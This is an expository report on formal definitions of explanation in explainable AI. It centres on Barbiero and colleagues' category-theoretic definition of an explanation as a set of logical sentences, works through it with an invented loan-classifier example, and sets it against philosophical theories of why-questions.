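# Explanations as sets of logical sentences: formal definitions of explanation in explainable AI

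## What is being defined, and in what language?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to help people understand what an AI system does and why it produces its outputs. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased or loan applications into approved and refused. The thing to be explained, usually called the *explanandum*, may be the whole classifier, as when a regulator asks how a bank treats applicants in general, or a single output, as when an applicant asks why the bank refused their loan. Whatever does the explaining is usually called the *explanans*.

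In an invented example, three people apply for a loan, and a classifier decides each application from three facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether they carry heavy debt, and whether they have a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if they cannot. It approves an applicant exactly when they have a guarantor, or when they have a steady income and no heavy debt.

| Applicant | Steady income | Heavy debt | Guarantor | Decision |
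|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no | approve |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | approve |
| Cara | yes | yes | no | refuse |

A classifier is easy to explain if its rule fits in one line. Most of the classifiers that are hard to explain are neural networks, because nobody can read a rule off the thousands or even billions of numerical parameters that determine their behaviour.

XAI methods differ in what they return. The most common approach, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance. Ana would get three scores, for income, debt and guarantor. A global method assigns one set of scores to the classifier as a whole, while a local method computes a new set for each applicant. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) gives the example of Grad-CAM, an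 algorithm that outputs a heat map of the features that mattered. Other methods return rules, such as "if income is steady and debt is not heavy, approve", and others return text.

The differences between methods are clear in *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), which compares three of them. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used, vary the input, record how the classifier responds, and fit a simple linear function to the results. The user gets that function's weights. MDNet, which diagnoses bladder cancer from images, writes a diagnosis and pairs each word with a 14-by-14 grid of weights over the image. People call all of these outputs explanations, but it is not obvious what a list of weights and a written diagnosis have in common that justifies using the same word for both.

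### Three informal definitions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of explanation. Palacio and colleagues collected definitions from the literature and found explanation described as a simple approximation of a complex system, a collection of features that contributed to a decision, and an assignment of causal responsibility, among other things. They complained that each new method tends to come with its own notion of explanation, so nobody can compare the results.

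In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting user studies, extracted the definitions and counted the words in them. Definitions of "explanation" often used content words such as "recommendation", "reason" and "feature", while definitions of "XAI" more often mentioned goals such as transparency and trust. The word "AI" appeared 45 times in the definitions of XAI and never in those of explanation. Word counts are a crude measure, and "recommendation" probably appears so often because many of the articles deal with recommender systems. Zhang and colleagues also noted that researchers often use "explainability" interchangeably with "interpretability", "understandability" or "transparency", and they concluded that the field still lacks a unified, operational definition.

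In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (2023), Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues propose defining an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal vocabulary. They argue that without a rigorous definition, researchers end up with ill-posed questions, cluttered taxonomies and a narrow view of where the field could go. They start from three informal definitions and claim that their formal one covers them all.

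The shortest of these definitions comes from Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology offer XAI. It defines an explanation as "an answer to a why-question", which specifies what an explanation must do but not what form it takes. If Ana asks why the bank approved her, "you have a steady income and no heavy debt" is an answer. A bar chart might be one too. "Because the computer said so" is also grammatically an answer, and the short definition doesn't exclude it. Elsewhere, Miller holds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, so Cara's question may call for different answers depending on whether she is comparing herself with Ana or with Ben. He applies the definition only to explanation as a product. He also uses "explanation" for the mental process of finding causes and the social process of communicating them,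 and he allows that explanations can answer what-questions and how-questions.

Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods for deep neural networks, are much more specific about the material. For them an explanation is "additional meta information" describing the importance or relevance of an input's features to a particular output, and either the classifier itself or a separate algorithm may generate it. They add a formula. If an input is a list of *d* numbers, the explanation is generally a map from such lists to lists of the same length:

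E : ℝᵈ → ℝᵈ

An image gets a pixel map of the same size, and a text gets a score for each word. This format suits heat maps well but rules badly, because a list with one score per feature cannot record how the features combine. Ben's three scores could not show that his guarantor was enough for approval whatever his income and debt. Das and Rad do not follow the formula strictly, as they also mention explanations that use a decision tree as a stand-in for the network. The definition also does not specify what would make a relevance score correct, so two methods could give Ana different numbers while both meeting it.

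After reviewing existing definitions, Palacio and colleagues defined an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a human consumer understand something related to those facts. By facts they mean things nobody disputes about the system, such as the value of a parameter or the gradient of an error function. The description can take almost any form. They don't specify how to check that understanding has improved, or how much it must improve for a description to qualify. If only another machine consumes the output, they call the process verification, not explanation. Barbiero and colleagues quote the definition without its last words, "(by a human consumer)", and this omission has a fairly large effect on what counts as an explanation.

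The three definitions describe different things, not one thing at different levels of precision. Das and Rad define explanation as a product, whereas Palacio and colleagues define it as a process and reserve the word "explanans" for its output. Miller's definition requires an explanation to answer a why-question. Palacio and colleagues say an XAI method need not answer one, because learning that a classifier is unfair can be reason enough to stop using it, even if nobody knows the cause of the unfairness. A definition that covers all three therefore has to drop some of what each one requires.

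Part of the 2023 proposal is already present in everyday definitions of explanation. Palacio and colleagues also looked through dictionaries, and most of the entries they found treat an explanation as a statement. Wikipedia's begins "a set of statements". Barbiero and colleagues keep that idea but replace "statement" with a term that has an exact meaning in logic.

### The loan rule in logical notation

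A formal language starts from a signature, which is the list of non-logical symbols that its sentences may use. Four letters are enough for the loan classifier:

- s: the applicant has a steady income
- d: the applicant has heavy debt
- g: the applicant has a guarantor
- a: the classifier approves the applicant

The logical symbols come on top of these and mean the same in every signature: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (possibly both), → for "if … then", and ↔ for "exactly when". A sentence is any well-formed statement that uses only these symbols and the letters of the signature. The single letter s is a sentence, and so is s ∧ ¬d. So is the whole approval rule, in which everything to the right of ↔ belongs together:

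a ↔ (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g

The choice of signature limits what sentences can express. These four letters don't represent an applicant's age or postcode, so if the bank's real classifier used postcodes, no set of sentences in this signature could express that.

A sentence such as s ∧ ¬d is neither true nor false until we specify which applicant it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes this as missing information, which an interpretation supplies. A structure is such an interpretation. In a language this simple, it marks each letter true or false, so each structure describes one applicant and one decision. Ana's structure makes s and a true and d and g false. Ben's differs only in making g true. Cara's makes s and d true and g and a false.

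A sentence is then true or false only in a particular structure. The sentence s ∧ ¬d is true in Ana's and Ben's structures and false in Cara's. The sentence a → g means "if the classifier approves the applicant, the applicant has a guarantor". It is false in Ana's structure, since the classifier approved her without one, and true in Ben's. It is also true in Cara's, because the classifier did not approve her and logicians count an if-then sentence as true whenever its "if" part is false.

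Four letters allow sixteen structures. Eight of them make the approval rule true, one for each combination of income, debt and guarantor. Five of these are approvals and three are refusals. The other eight describe decisions this classifier never makes, such as refusing someone who has a guarantor. Logicians call a structure that makes a sentence true a "model" of that sentence, but machine-learning researchers use "model" for the trained system itself. This report uses "structure" and "classifier" to avoid confusion.

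Entailment compares sentences across structures. A set of sentences T entails a sentence φ, written T ⊨ φ, when every structure that makes all of T true also makes φ true. Take the approval rule together with s and ¬d. Exactly two structures make all three true, and they happen to be Ana's and Ben's. Both make a true, so

{a ↔ (s ∧ ¬d) ∨ g, s, ¬d} ⊨ a

Without ¬d, the entailment fails, because in Cara's structure the rule and s are true but a is false. It also fails without the rule, because s and ¬d can both be true in a structure where a is false. Entailment can also go from the decision to a fact about the applicant. The rule and ¬a entail ¬g, since the classifier never refuses anyone with a guarantor.

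The word "every" in the definition matters because it makes entailment cover applicants nobody has seen as well as those on record. Suppose someone has seen only the three applicants in the table. All three have a steady income, and the classifier approved exactly the two without heavy debt, so the much simpler sentence a ↔ ¬d is true in all three cases. The approval rule does not entail this sentence, because an applicant with a steady income, heavy debt and a guarantor would get the loan. That structure makes the rule true and the simpler sentence false. A pattern that holds for all the observed applicants may therefore still misdescribe the classifier.

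Richer logics can describe many applicants at once. In first-order logic, the letter s becomes a predicate S(x), "x has a steady income", and the other letters change in the same way. The rule begins with "for every x". A structure also needs a domain, the collection of objects that "every" ranges over. A single structure with Ana, Ben and Cara in its domain replaces the three separate ones above. The definition of entailment stays the same. For most purposes, the four-letter version is enough.

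The word "theory" also causes confusion, because logicians use it in two ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory is a set of sentences that someone uses to pick out the class of structures in which they are all true. *What is a logical theory?* (2019) gives as the standard notion a closed set of sentences, one that already contains everything it entails. The set containing the approval rule, s and ¬d is a theory only in the first, looser sense. It is not closed, because it entails a but does not contain it. To close it, one would have to add a, then a ∨ d, then a ∨ ¬d, and so on without end. The closed theory has exactly the same structures as the original three sentences, but it is infinite, so a letter to Ana could not list all of it. Barbiero and colleagues, in one version of their definition, use "theory" in the looser sense, for any set of sentences in a signature.

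Under their definition, {s, ¬d} could be an explanation of Ana's approval, with or without the approval rule added, provided that an explaining system produced the set. They admit that it is risky to define such an elusive notion while philosophers and psychologists still argue over it, and they present the definition as an invitation to more rigorous study. Three questions remain. Is it useful to identify explanations with sets of sentences when many XAI methods return pictures and numbers? Does the definition generalise the idea of an answer to a why-question, or does it only describe what such answers are made of? What does a formal definition add that a careful one in plain English would not?

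## How is an explanation defined as a set of sentences?

Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation, roughly, as a set of sentences that a system returns together with a prediction. The loan example used one logic and four letters, but they wanted a definition that would work in any logic and with any vocabulary. They therefore wrote it in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. The sentences come from an *institution*, which is a general description of a logical system. An *abstract explainer* is a general description of a system that returns both a prediction and an explanation.

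### Institutions

Institutions come from formal specification, the part of computer science concerned with exact logical descriptions of what a program should do. By the late 1970s, people were writing these descriptions in many different logics. In *Institutions*, the standard paper on the subject, Goguen and Burstall (1992) complain of a "population explosion" among logical systems and point out that many useful results don't depend on the choice of logic. They wanted to prove those results once, for all logics. The name was partly a joke, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*. The camps around rival formalisms had their own conferences and user groups, so they were already institutions in the ordinary sense.

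An institution consists of four things:

- Sign, a collection of signatures, together with the translations between them, which are the signature morphisms
- Sen, which assigns to each signature Σ the set Sen(Σ) of its sentences
- Mod, which assigns to each signature Σ the collection Mod(Σ) of its structures (the name comes from "model", the logicians' word for a structure)
- ⊨, which records, for each signature, which structures make which sentences true

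Sen and Mod are functors, meaning that they act on the translations as well as on the signatures. If ρ translates the vocabulary Σ into Σ′, then Sen maps every sentence e over Σ to a sentence ρ(e) over Σ′. Translating in two steps through a third vocabulary must give the same result as translating directly. Mod works in the opposite direction, mapping every structure M′ for Σ′ to a structure for Σ, called the *reduct* of M′ and written M′|ρ.

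In the full definition, Mod(Σ) also contains arrows between structures. Goguen and Burstall allow a simpler version without these arrows, which is enough here because the definition of explanation does not use them.

The four parts have to satisfy one requirement, the Satisfaction Condition. For every translation ρ from Σ to Σ′, every sentence e over Σ and every structure M′ for Σ′,

M′ ⊨ ρ(e) exactly when M′|ρ ⊨ e

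Goguen and Burstall sum this up as "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

In propositional logic, the logic of the loan example, all of this is quite concrete. A signature is a set of letters, and any function from one set of letters to another counts as a signature morphism. Suppose a second bank keeps its records with five letters: p for regular pay, l for large debts, c for a co-signer, y for a positive decision and h for owning a home. A translation ρ from the first bank's vocabulary sends s to p, d to l, g to c and a to y. No letter goes to h. To translate a sentence, one replaces each letter, so that s ∧ ¬d becomes p ∧ ¬l and the approval rule becomes

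y ↔ (p ∧ ¬l) ∨ c

The second bank approved Dina, who has regular pay, no large debts and no co-signer, and who owns her home. Her description in the first bank's letters gives each letter the truth value of its translation. So s is true because p is, d is false because l is, and h is left out. The resulting structure, called the reduct of Dina's structure, is the same as Ana's. Ana's structure doesn't determine one for the second bank, because nothing in her record shows whether she owns a home. Translation therefore takes sentences from the first bank's language to the second's, while the reduct takes structures from the second's to the first's.

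By the Satisfaction Condition, p ∧ ¬l is true of Dina exactly when s ∧ ¬d is true of Ana, and both are true. The general proof for propositional logic is short. The condition holds for single letters because of how the reduct is built. It also holds for longer sentences, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts, and ¬ and ∧ work the same way in both vocabularies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof can be much harder for logics with quantifiers such as "for every x".

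Preserving truth in this sense is a weak condition, because it allows a translation to merge letters. Suppose a third bank has a single letter f, "has financial backing", to which both s and g translate. The sentence s ∧ ¬g is true of Ana, who has an income but no guarantor, but its translation is f ∧ ¬f, which is true of nobody. The condition still holds, since every structure from the third bank, read back into the old letters, gives s and g the same value and so makes s ∧ ¬g false. Ana's situation just can't be described using f alone. Merging also creates new entailments. Goguen and Burstall prove that if a set of sentences entails a conclusion, the translated set entails the translated conclusion, but they warn that the converse can fail. Here s does not entail g, but both translate to f, which entails itself.

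The definition of an institution requires very little. An institution can have a single signature whose only translation leaves everything unchanged, so the Satisfaction Condition holds automatically. Its sentences can then be any collection of things, such as photographs, its structures can be any other collection, and truth can be any relation between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that institutions are so abstract that they include examples hardly anyone would recognise as logical systems. Defining an explanation as a set of sentences therefore places no restriction on what those sentences can be until someone chooses a particular institution.

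### The abstract explainer

A classifier takes an input from a set X and parameters from a set P and returns an output in a set Y. In symbols, with × for pairing,

μ : X × P → Y

Barbiero and colleagues describe an explaining system by adding one more output:

η : X × P → Y × E

For the loan classifier, X contains the eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor, and Y contains "approve" and "refuse". If the classifier were a neural network, P would contain its possible weights. E contains the explanations the system can return. Given Ana's three facts, the system might return the pair (approve, {s, ¬d}).

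At the abstract level, though, X, P, Y and E are only placeholders, and η is only an arrow between them. A functor that Barbiero and colleagues call a *translator* assigns actual data to each placeholder and an actual function to η. (It is unrelated to the translations between vocabularies above.) Because the translator is a functor, whenever the output of one arrow feeds into another in the abstract diagram, the corresponding functions must fit together in the same way.

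The same arrow also covers systems that give no explanations. For these, the translator assigns E a one-element set, {∗}. An applicant learns no more from the output (approve, ∗) than from "approve", since ∗ is the only value the explanation could take. An ordinary neural network is therefore a special case of an explainer.

Strictly speaking, the translator fills each box with a *stream*, which is an endless sequence of sets, one for each time step. The function at a given step may use all the inputs up to that step. Barbiero and colleagues include time so that they can describe training. A second arrow, the optimiser, takes the system's output, the correct output and the current parameters, and returns new parameters for the next step. In a standard feed-forward network, only the function's parameters change from step to step, but in neural architecture search, where a program looks for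 a good network design, the function itself may change too.

The explainer can also be a separate program from the classifier that made the decision, because its input can include another system's inputs, outputs and parameters. The formalism therefore covers a program that explains a previously trained network.

The arrow η specifies the types of the input and output but does not constrain how the explanation relates to the prediction. A system that approved Ana and returned {d}, which is false of her, would also have the right form.

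### From April 2023 to the conference version

The first version, from April 2023, defines an explanation in Definition 3.12. Given an institution, one of its signatures Σ and an explainer, an explanation is a set of Σ-sentences, "i.e. a Σ-theory".

The September 2023 version moves the definition to Definition 4.3 and widens it to cover two kinds of explanation. A *syntactic* explanation is a set of Σ-sentences, and a *semantic* explanation is a structure that satisfies such a set. Definition 3.5 divides explainers into the same two kinds. Barbiero and colleagues give proof systems from logic as examples of syntactic explainers. They count most existing XAI methods as semantic because these return concrete values tied to one particular problem, such as the pixels of one image.

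Under the April definition, a heat map could count as an explanation only after someone had rewritten it as sentences. With the addition, a heat map can count as it is under the September version. But Barbiero and colleagues argue that semantic explanations are limited in reach and robustness because they are tied to a specific case, and they would like to see more work on turning them into syntactic ones.

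In 2024, Barbiero and colleagues presented a further version, with Giannini as first author, at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Valletta. Its abstract lists almost the same achievements as the September one: the framework describes existing learning systems, defines "explanation" formally, gives taxonomies of XAI methods a theoretical basis, and helps researchers analyse aspects of explanation that they often overlook. But Barbiero and colleagues framed the work more modestly. In September they announced the first mathematically rigorous definitions in the field, whereas in 2024 they introduced "a unifying mathematical framework" that allows such definitions. They also dropped the statement that the framework promotes ethical and secure deployment of AI. They now offer an unambiguous language that computer scientists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians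 could share.

### The plane example

To illustrate Definition 4.3, Barbiero and colleagues imagine an explainer that recognises things such as planes and birds. Its signature in propositional logic includes letters for "it flies", "it is an animal" and "it is a plane". A syntactic explanation could then be the sentence

x_flies ∧ ¬x_animal → x_plane

or in words, "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". Three letters allow eight structures, and this sentence is true in seven of them. The exception is something that flies, is not an animal and is not a plane, such as a helicopter. As a claim about the world the sentence is false, then, but it could still be a perfectly accurate description of a classifier that calls every helicopter a plane.

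The sentence is a general rule, and it entails x_plane only when combined with the facts that this particular object flies and is not an animal. Ana's {s, ¬d}, by contrast, contains facts about one applicant and no rule. The definition allows an explanation to consist of either rules or facts.

Barbiero and colleagues' example of a semantic explanation is the sentence's truth function, the table that lists whether the sentence is true or false in each of the eight structures. This is puzzling because they define a semantic explanation as a structure that satisfies the sentence, and a structure in propositional logic corresponds to a single row of the table. The truth function is the whole table, including the helicopter row, where the sentence is false. The example would fit better if a semantic explanation were the collection of all structures that satisfy the sentence, because those seven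 rows determine the truth function completely.

The difference matters for the loan classifier. As written, the definition makes any structure that satisfies {s, ¬d} a semantic explanation, including two in which the bank refuses the applicant, although this classifier would never do so. Adding the approval rule to the set removes those two structures, but the definition does not require this.

### One sentence or many?

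Definitions 3.5 and 4.3 don't quite match. In Definition 3.5, a syntactic explainer fills E with a stream of one sentence per step, but in Definition 4.3 an explanation is a set of sentences. A syntactic explainer therefore cannot return both sentences of {s, ¬d} to Ana in one step. It could return them over two steps, but then the second step would no longer be free for Ben.

In many logics, sentences can be combined into one by joining them with "and". For example, s ∧ ¬d is true in exactly the structures where s and ¬d are both true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an institution *has conjunctions* when any two of its sentences have such a joint sentence. Repeating the step reduces any non-empty finite set to a single sentence. For the empty set, one needs a sentence that is true in every structure, such as s ∨ ¬s in propositional logic.

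In the loan classifier, even an infinite set of sentences over s, d, g and a is equivalent to a single sentence. The sixteen structures can be divided in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways into those that satisfy a set of sentences and those that don't, and some single sentence produces each division. With infinitely many letters, an infinite set may have no such equivalent. For example, the set that contains every letter is satisfied only when all of them are true, but a sentence has finite length, so it can mention only finitely many letters and doesn't constrain the rest.

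Some logics lack conjunctions altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names equational logic, where every sentence is an equation, and Horn-clause logic, which underlies the programming language Prolog. In a simple version of Horn-clause logic, every sentence is one if-then rule with no negation in it. Write n for "no heavy debt". The loan classifier's grounds for approval then become two rules:

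s ∧ n → a

g → a

No single rule of this form is equivalent to the pair. The only one that entails both has no conditions, so it approves everyone. Many XAI methods return lists of if-then rules, so this case is not unusual. The easiest fix would be to let the explainer return a set of sentences at each step, which would make the two definitions agree in every institution.

A second mismatch is that Definition 4.3 applies the word "explanation" to E, the whole type, rather than to the output for a particular input. Taken literally, this gives Ana and Cara the same explanation, which is everything the explainer could return to anyone. If the explainer can return any sentence in the signature, E includes both s and ¬s. No structure makes both true, so a semantic explanation could not exist. Barbiero and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since their plane example picks out one sentence.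 The sensible reading is that an explanation is the second element of the pair that η returns for a given input and parameters.

### Does "theory" mean a closed theory?

The April definition equates a set of Σ-sentences with a Σ-theory, and whether this is correct depends on which founding text one follows. Goguen and Burstall define a *presentation* as a signature with any collection of sentences over it, and a *theory* as a presentation closed under entailment. By that definition, {s, ¬d} is only a presentation. Their abstract, however, describes theories more loosely as "just collections of sentences over a fixed signature".

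Goguen later adopted the looser usage. His web page *Institutions* (Goguen, 2006) calls any set of sentences over a signature a theory, and one that equals its closure a "closed theory". The appendix to the April version does the same, taking its definitions from another of Goguen's later papers. It introduces closed theories separately, in defining a "formal concept" as a set of sentences paired with a collection of structures so that each determines the other. So "i.e. a Σ-theory" is correct by the appendix's definitions but not by those of 1992.

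The looser reading also makes more sense for explanations, because an explainer running on a computer cannot return an infinite closed theory. It can only return a finite set of sentences from which the rest of the theory follows, and a presentation serves this purpose.

### Why so general?

Barbiero and colleagues made their definition this general partly because XAI methods don't share a language, and they wanted a single theory that covers all of them. With institutions, they can define "explanation" once and leave the choice of logic to whoever applies the definition. They also want to use signature morphisms to translate an explanation from one system's vocabulary into another's, and they suggest studying communication between explaining systems, and even understanding, in this way. Earlier categorical work had described learning by gradients, the method that trains most neural networks,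 and they used streams so that their theory could also cover systems that learn in other ways.

Much of this machinery is unnecessary for the definition itself. Definition 4.3 needs a signature, its sentences, its structures and a relation of truth between them, and ordinary propositional logic has all four. Translations between signatures matter only when someone compares explanations in different vocabularies. Streams matter during training, but a plain function is enough for a classifier with fixed parameters. The definition can be stated without category theory: once a logic and a signature are chosen, an explanation is any set of sentences that an explainer returns for an input, or any structure that satisfies such a set.

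Barbiero and colleagues discuss limitations in both 2023 versions of their paper. In April they admitted that defining explanation at all is risky. In September they instead called it challenging, and added that readers have to engage with abstract categorical structures. They think a unified theory of the field is worth that effort, but it is a fairly large effort to ask for a language they hope cognitive scientists will share.

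## Does the definition generalise answers to why-questions?

In their April 2023 version, Barbiero and colleagues start from Miller's idea that an explanation answers a why-question and say they "generalize this idea". They argue in September that sentences and structures "can provide any form of statement" about the explaining system and its inputs and outputs, including an answer to a why-question, so the definition covers such answers.

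Whether this works depends on what "generalise" means. It could stand for at least three claims:

- One can write every answer to a why-question as a set of sentences.
- Nothing counts as an explanation unless it answers a why-question.
- The definition keeps whatever it is that makes a statement an answer.

The argument supports the claim about writing answers down, but it gives no reason to think that a set of sentences has to answer anything. The set {s ∨ ¬s} qualifies as an explanation, although "the applicant has a steady income or doesn't" answers no question that Ana is likely to ask. Barbiero and colleagues probably wouldn't object, since a generalisation normally includes new cases.

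Losing what makes something an answer is more serious. Rectangles generalise squares, and we can recover the squares by requiring all four sides to be equal, because every rectangle has sides to compare. Recovering the answers from the sets of sentences requires a condition that refers to a question, but a set of sentences doesn't specify a question.

An explainer returns its sentences with a prediction, but this pair does not necessarily answer a why-question. One could read (approve, {s, ¬d}) as an answer to "why approve?", with the prediction specifying the question. However, the sentences need not support the prediction, and "why approve?" may be only part of a question.

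### Answers that are hard to write down

Even the claim about writing answers down needs a caveat, because some answers are better shown. Miller imagines a system that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it concluded that the animal in one picture has eight legs rather than six, and it replies that it counted them and highlights all eight on the image. Sentences listing the coordinates of each leg would carry the same information, but the user would have to plot them to see the legs. The September version handles this case better, because a structure could include the marked image. Demonstrations are harder to capture. A bank clerk could change one entry on Cara's form and let her watch the decision change. A sentence can report what happened, but Cara would then have to trust the clerk's report.

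The choice of signature matters too. When Miller's user asks how the system knows that spiders have eight legs, the system cites its training set, where almost all the eight-legged animals had the label "spider". The loan signature has no letters for training data, so it could not express a similar answer about Ana. For any given answer, there is probably a signature that expresses it, but there may be no single signature that expresses them all. And since an institution can count anything as a sentence, the claim that the definition generalises answers to why-questions is almost guaranteed to hold, and we learn little from it about answers in particular.

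### Topic, contrast class and relevance

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim tied explanation to "why?" in 1948, but Sylvain Bromberger made the questions themselves the object of study in *Why-Questions* (1966). As Miller summarises him, a why-question consists of the word "why" and a yes-or-no question. The presupposition is whatever the questioner takes to be the case. "Why did the classifier approve Cara?" falsely presupposes that the classifier approved Cara, so the right response is to correct that presupposition.

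Bromberger also had a view about what answers look like. They rely on what he called an abnormic law, a general rule that lists its own exceptions. For example, no English word has an umlaut except those borrowed from a language that spells them with one, and this is why "Grünbaum" has an umlaut. An answer of this kind for Ana would be that the classifier refuses everyone without a guarantor, except people with a steady income and no heavy debt, and that she is one of the exceptions. The approval rule entails this law:

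¬g → (a ↔ s ∧ ¬d)

Paul Teller published counterexamples to Bromberger's analysis in 1974, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *On Why Questions*.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought Bromberger needed these laws only because he had overlooked an unstated "rather than". His example, in chapter 5 of *The Scientific Image* (1980), is "Why did Adam eat the apple?". Someone may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question well but the first poorly. Bromberger's form, "why is it the case that Adam ate the apple?", doesn't distinguish between them.

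Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question with three things. The *topic* is the statement to be explained. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. If P₁ is the topic and P₂ to Pₙ are the other alternatives, a direct answer has the form

P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Pₙ ∧ C

where C, the *core*, is the part that normally follows "because". The core must also stand in the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class. On this theory, the word "because" signals nothing more than that.

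Two why-questions can have the same wording but different relevance relations. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish asking why an AI system behaved as it did from asking why its behaviour is correct. "Why did the classifier approve Ana?" could mean either. Her income and lack of debt answer the question about behaviour, but the question about correctness needs an answer such as "people in her position usually repay", which the loan signature cannot express.

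In the same chapter, reprinted in part as *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen says that an explanation "is an answer", which is not the same thing as a list of propositions. He compares this to the difference between being a son and being a man. Every son is a man and every man is somebody's son, but being a son is a relation to someone else. He even denies that an omniscient being would have a complete explanation of anything. It would have all the information needed to answer any question, but information becomes an explanation only in relation to a question. In the loan classifier example, the approval rule and the table of applicants contain everything there is to know about the three decisions, but someone still has to pick out the part that answers Cara's question.

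Barbiero and colleagues took almost exactly this step in April 2023, when they identified an explanation with a set of sentences. Van Fraassen could accept that every explanation contains sentences and still object that their definition omits the explanation's relation to a why-question, just as a definition of "man" omits a son's relation to a parent.

### Four questions about one classifier

Comparing two applicants takes the first-order version of the rule, in which A(ana) means that the classifier approves Ana. For every x,

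A(x) ↔ (S(x) ∧ ¬D(x)) ∨ G(x)

| Question | Contrast class | What an answer should cite |
|---|---|---|
| Why approve Ana rather than refuse her? | A(ana), ¬A(ana) | her steady income and her lack of heavy debt |
| Why approve Ana rather than Cara? | A(ana), A(cara) | the difference in debt |
| Why approve Ben rather than Cara? | A(ben), A(cara) | the difference in debt, or Ben's guarantor |
| Why approve Ana rather than Ben? | A(ana), A(ben) | nothing, because the classifier approved both |

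The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for such answers, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the Difference Condition. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the thing that happened that has no counterpart in the history of the thing that didn't. Ana's steady income helped get her approved, but Cara has one too, so it cannot explain why the classifier approved Ana rather than Cara. Ana's lack of heavy debt can explain this, because Cara's history has no counterpart to it. Ben differs from Cara in two ways, and either difference passes the test.

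When there are only two possible decisions, adding "rather than refuse her" to "why approve Ana?" doesn't change the question. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires citing all the causes of P, and Ana's question does need both facts. When a classifier has more than two classes, the contrast can reduce what an explanation needs to cite. Miller's system can explain why it called an animal a beetle rather than a spider by citing its six legs, even though six legs don't distinguish a beetle from a bee or a fly.

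Miller concludes that XAI methods should find out which alternative, or *foil*, the user has in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017), a later paper he co-wrote, notes that strictly speaking the questions are contrastive, and that most researchers in the field think all why-questions are. But Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some people only want to know how a fact came about and have no foil in mind. The questions they list as having a foil include comparisons over time, such as why the classifier refused Cara in March and approved her in June.

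Van Fraassen also says how to judge answers, though with less confidence than in the rest of the theory. An answer favours the topic most if, together with suitable background, it entails the topic and the falsity of the alternatives. For Ana and Cara, the background could be the approval rule plus their shared features, a steady income and no guarantor. Adding ¬D(ana) and D(cara) then entails A(ana) and ¬A(cara), so this answer favours the topic as much as possible. S(ana) adds nothing because it is already in the background. Van Fraassen admits that he can't say much about how to select the background, so that choice depends on the context too.

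Under the 2023 definition, {¬D(ana), D(cara)} and {S(ana), ¬D(ana)} are both explanations. The definition provides no way to express that the debt comparison answers the question about Cara but isn't enough to explain why the classifier didn't refuse Ana. Her lack of debt and the rule don't together entail approval, since the classifier also refuses debt-free people who have neither an income nor a guarantor. The definition also provides no way to mark the question about Ana and Ben as mistaken, so an explainer could answer it with {S(ana), ¬D(ana)} and still meet the definition.

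### Could anything be an answer?

Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to address an old puzzle. The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but the length of the shadow doesn't normally explain the height, even though we can calculate either from the other with the same trigonometry. He tells a story about a man who builds a tower to a particular height so that its shadow will cover a terrace every evening. If the story is true, the shadow does explain the height, because the question is now about what the builder wanted.

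Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, accepted that a context like this can exist but thought the solution allowed far too many things to count as answers. According to Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon argued that the formal definition doesn't restrict which relations can serve as relevance relations. For any two true statements, one can choose a relation that connects only the first of them to a question about the second. The first statement is then the core of the only answer to that question, however unrelated the two are.

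In another example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other dates in that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then seems to count as an explanation of his death. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen must either let anything count as an explanation or restrict the relevance relation in a way that gives theories an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, a virtue he denied they had.

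Lloyd and Anderson reply, following Alan Richardson, that the restriction is already in van Fraassen's book, where he wrote that "No factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then selects only among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology isn't accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon quoted the passage, but they treated it as a rule for grading answers and overlooked its use in rejecting questions. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context.

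The reply seems right about van Fraassen's overall view but less convincing about his formal definition, which doesn't include the restriction. When he introduces the relevance relation, he says that a request for the events leading up to something could allow "even spells cast by witches", because the evaluation of answers comes later. So Kitcher and Salmon have a point about the definition taken by itself, and Lloyd and Anderson defend it with a principle from the surrounding text. Lloyd and Anderson respond to the dilemma that we can tell which relations are objective only by using accepted theories, and that anyone who wants more is relying on a prior commitment to realism.

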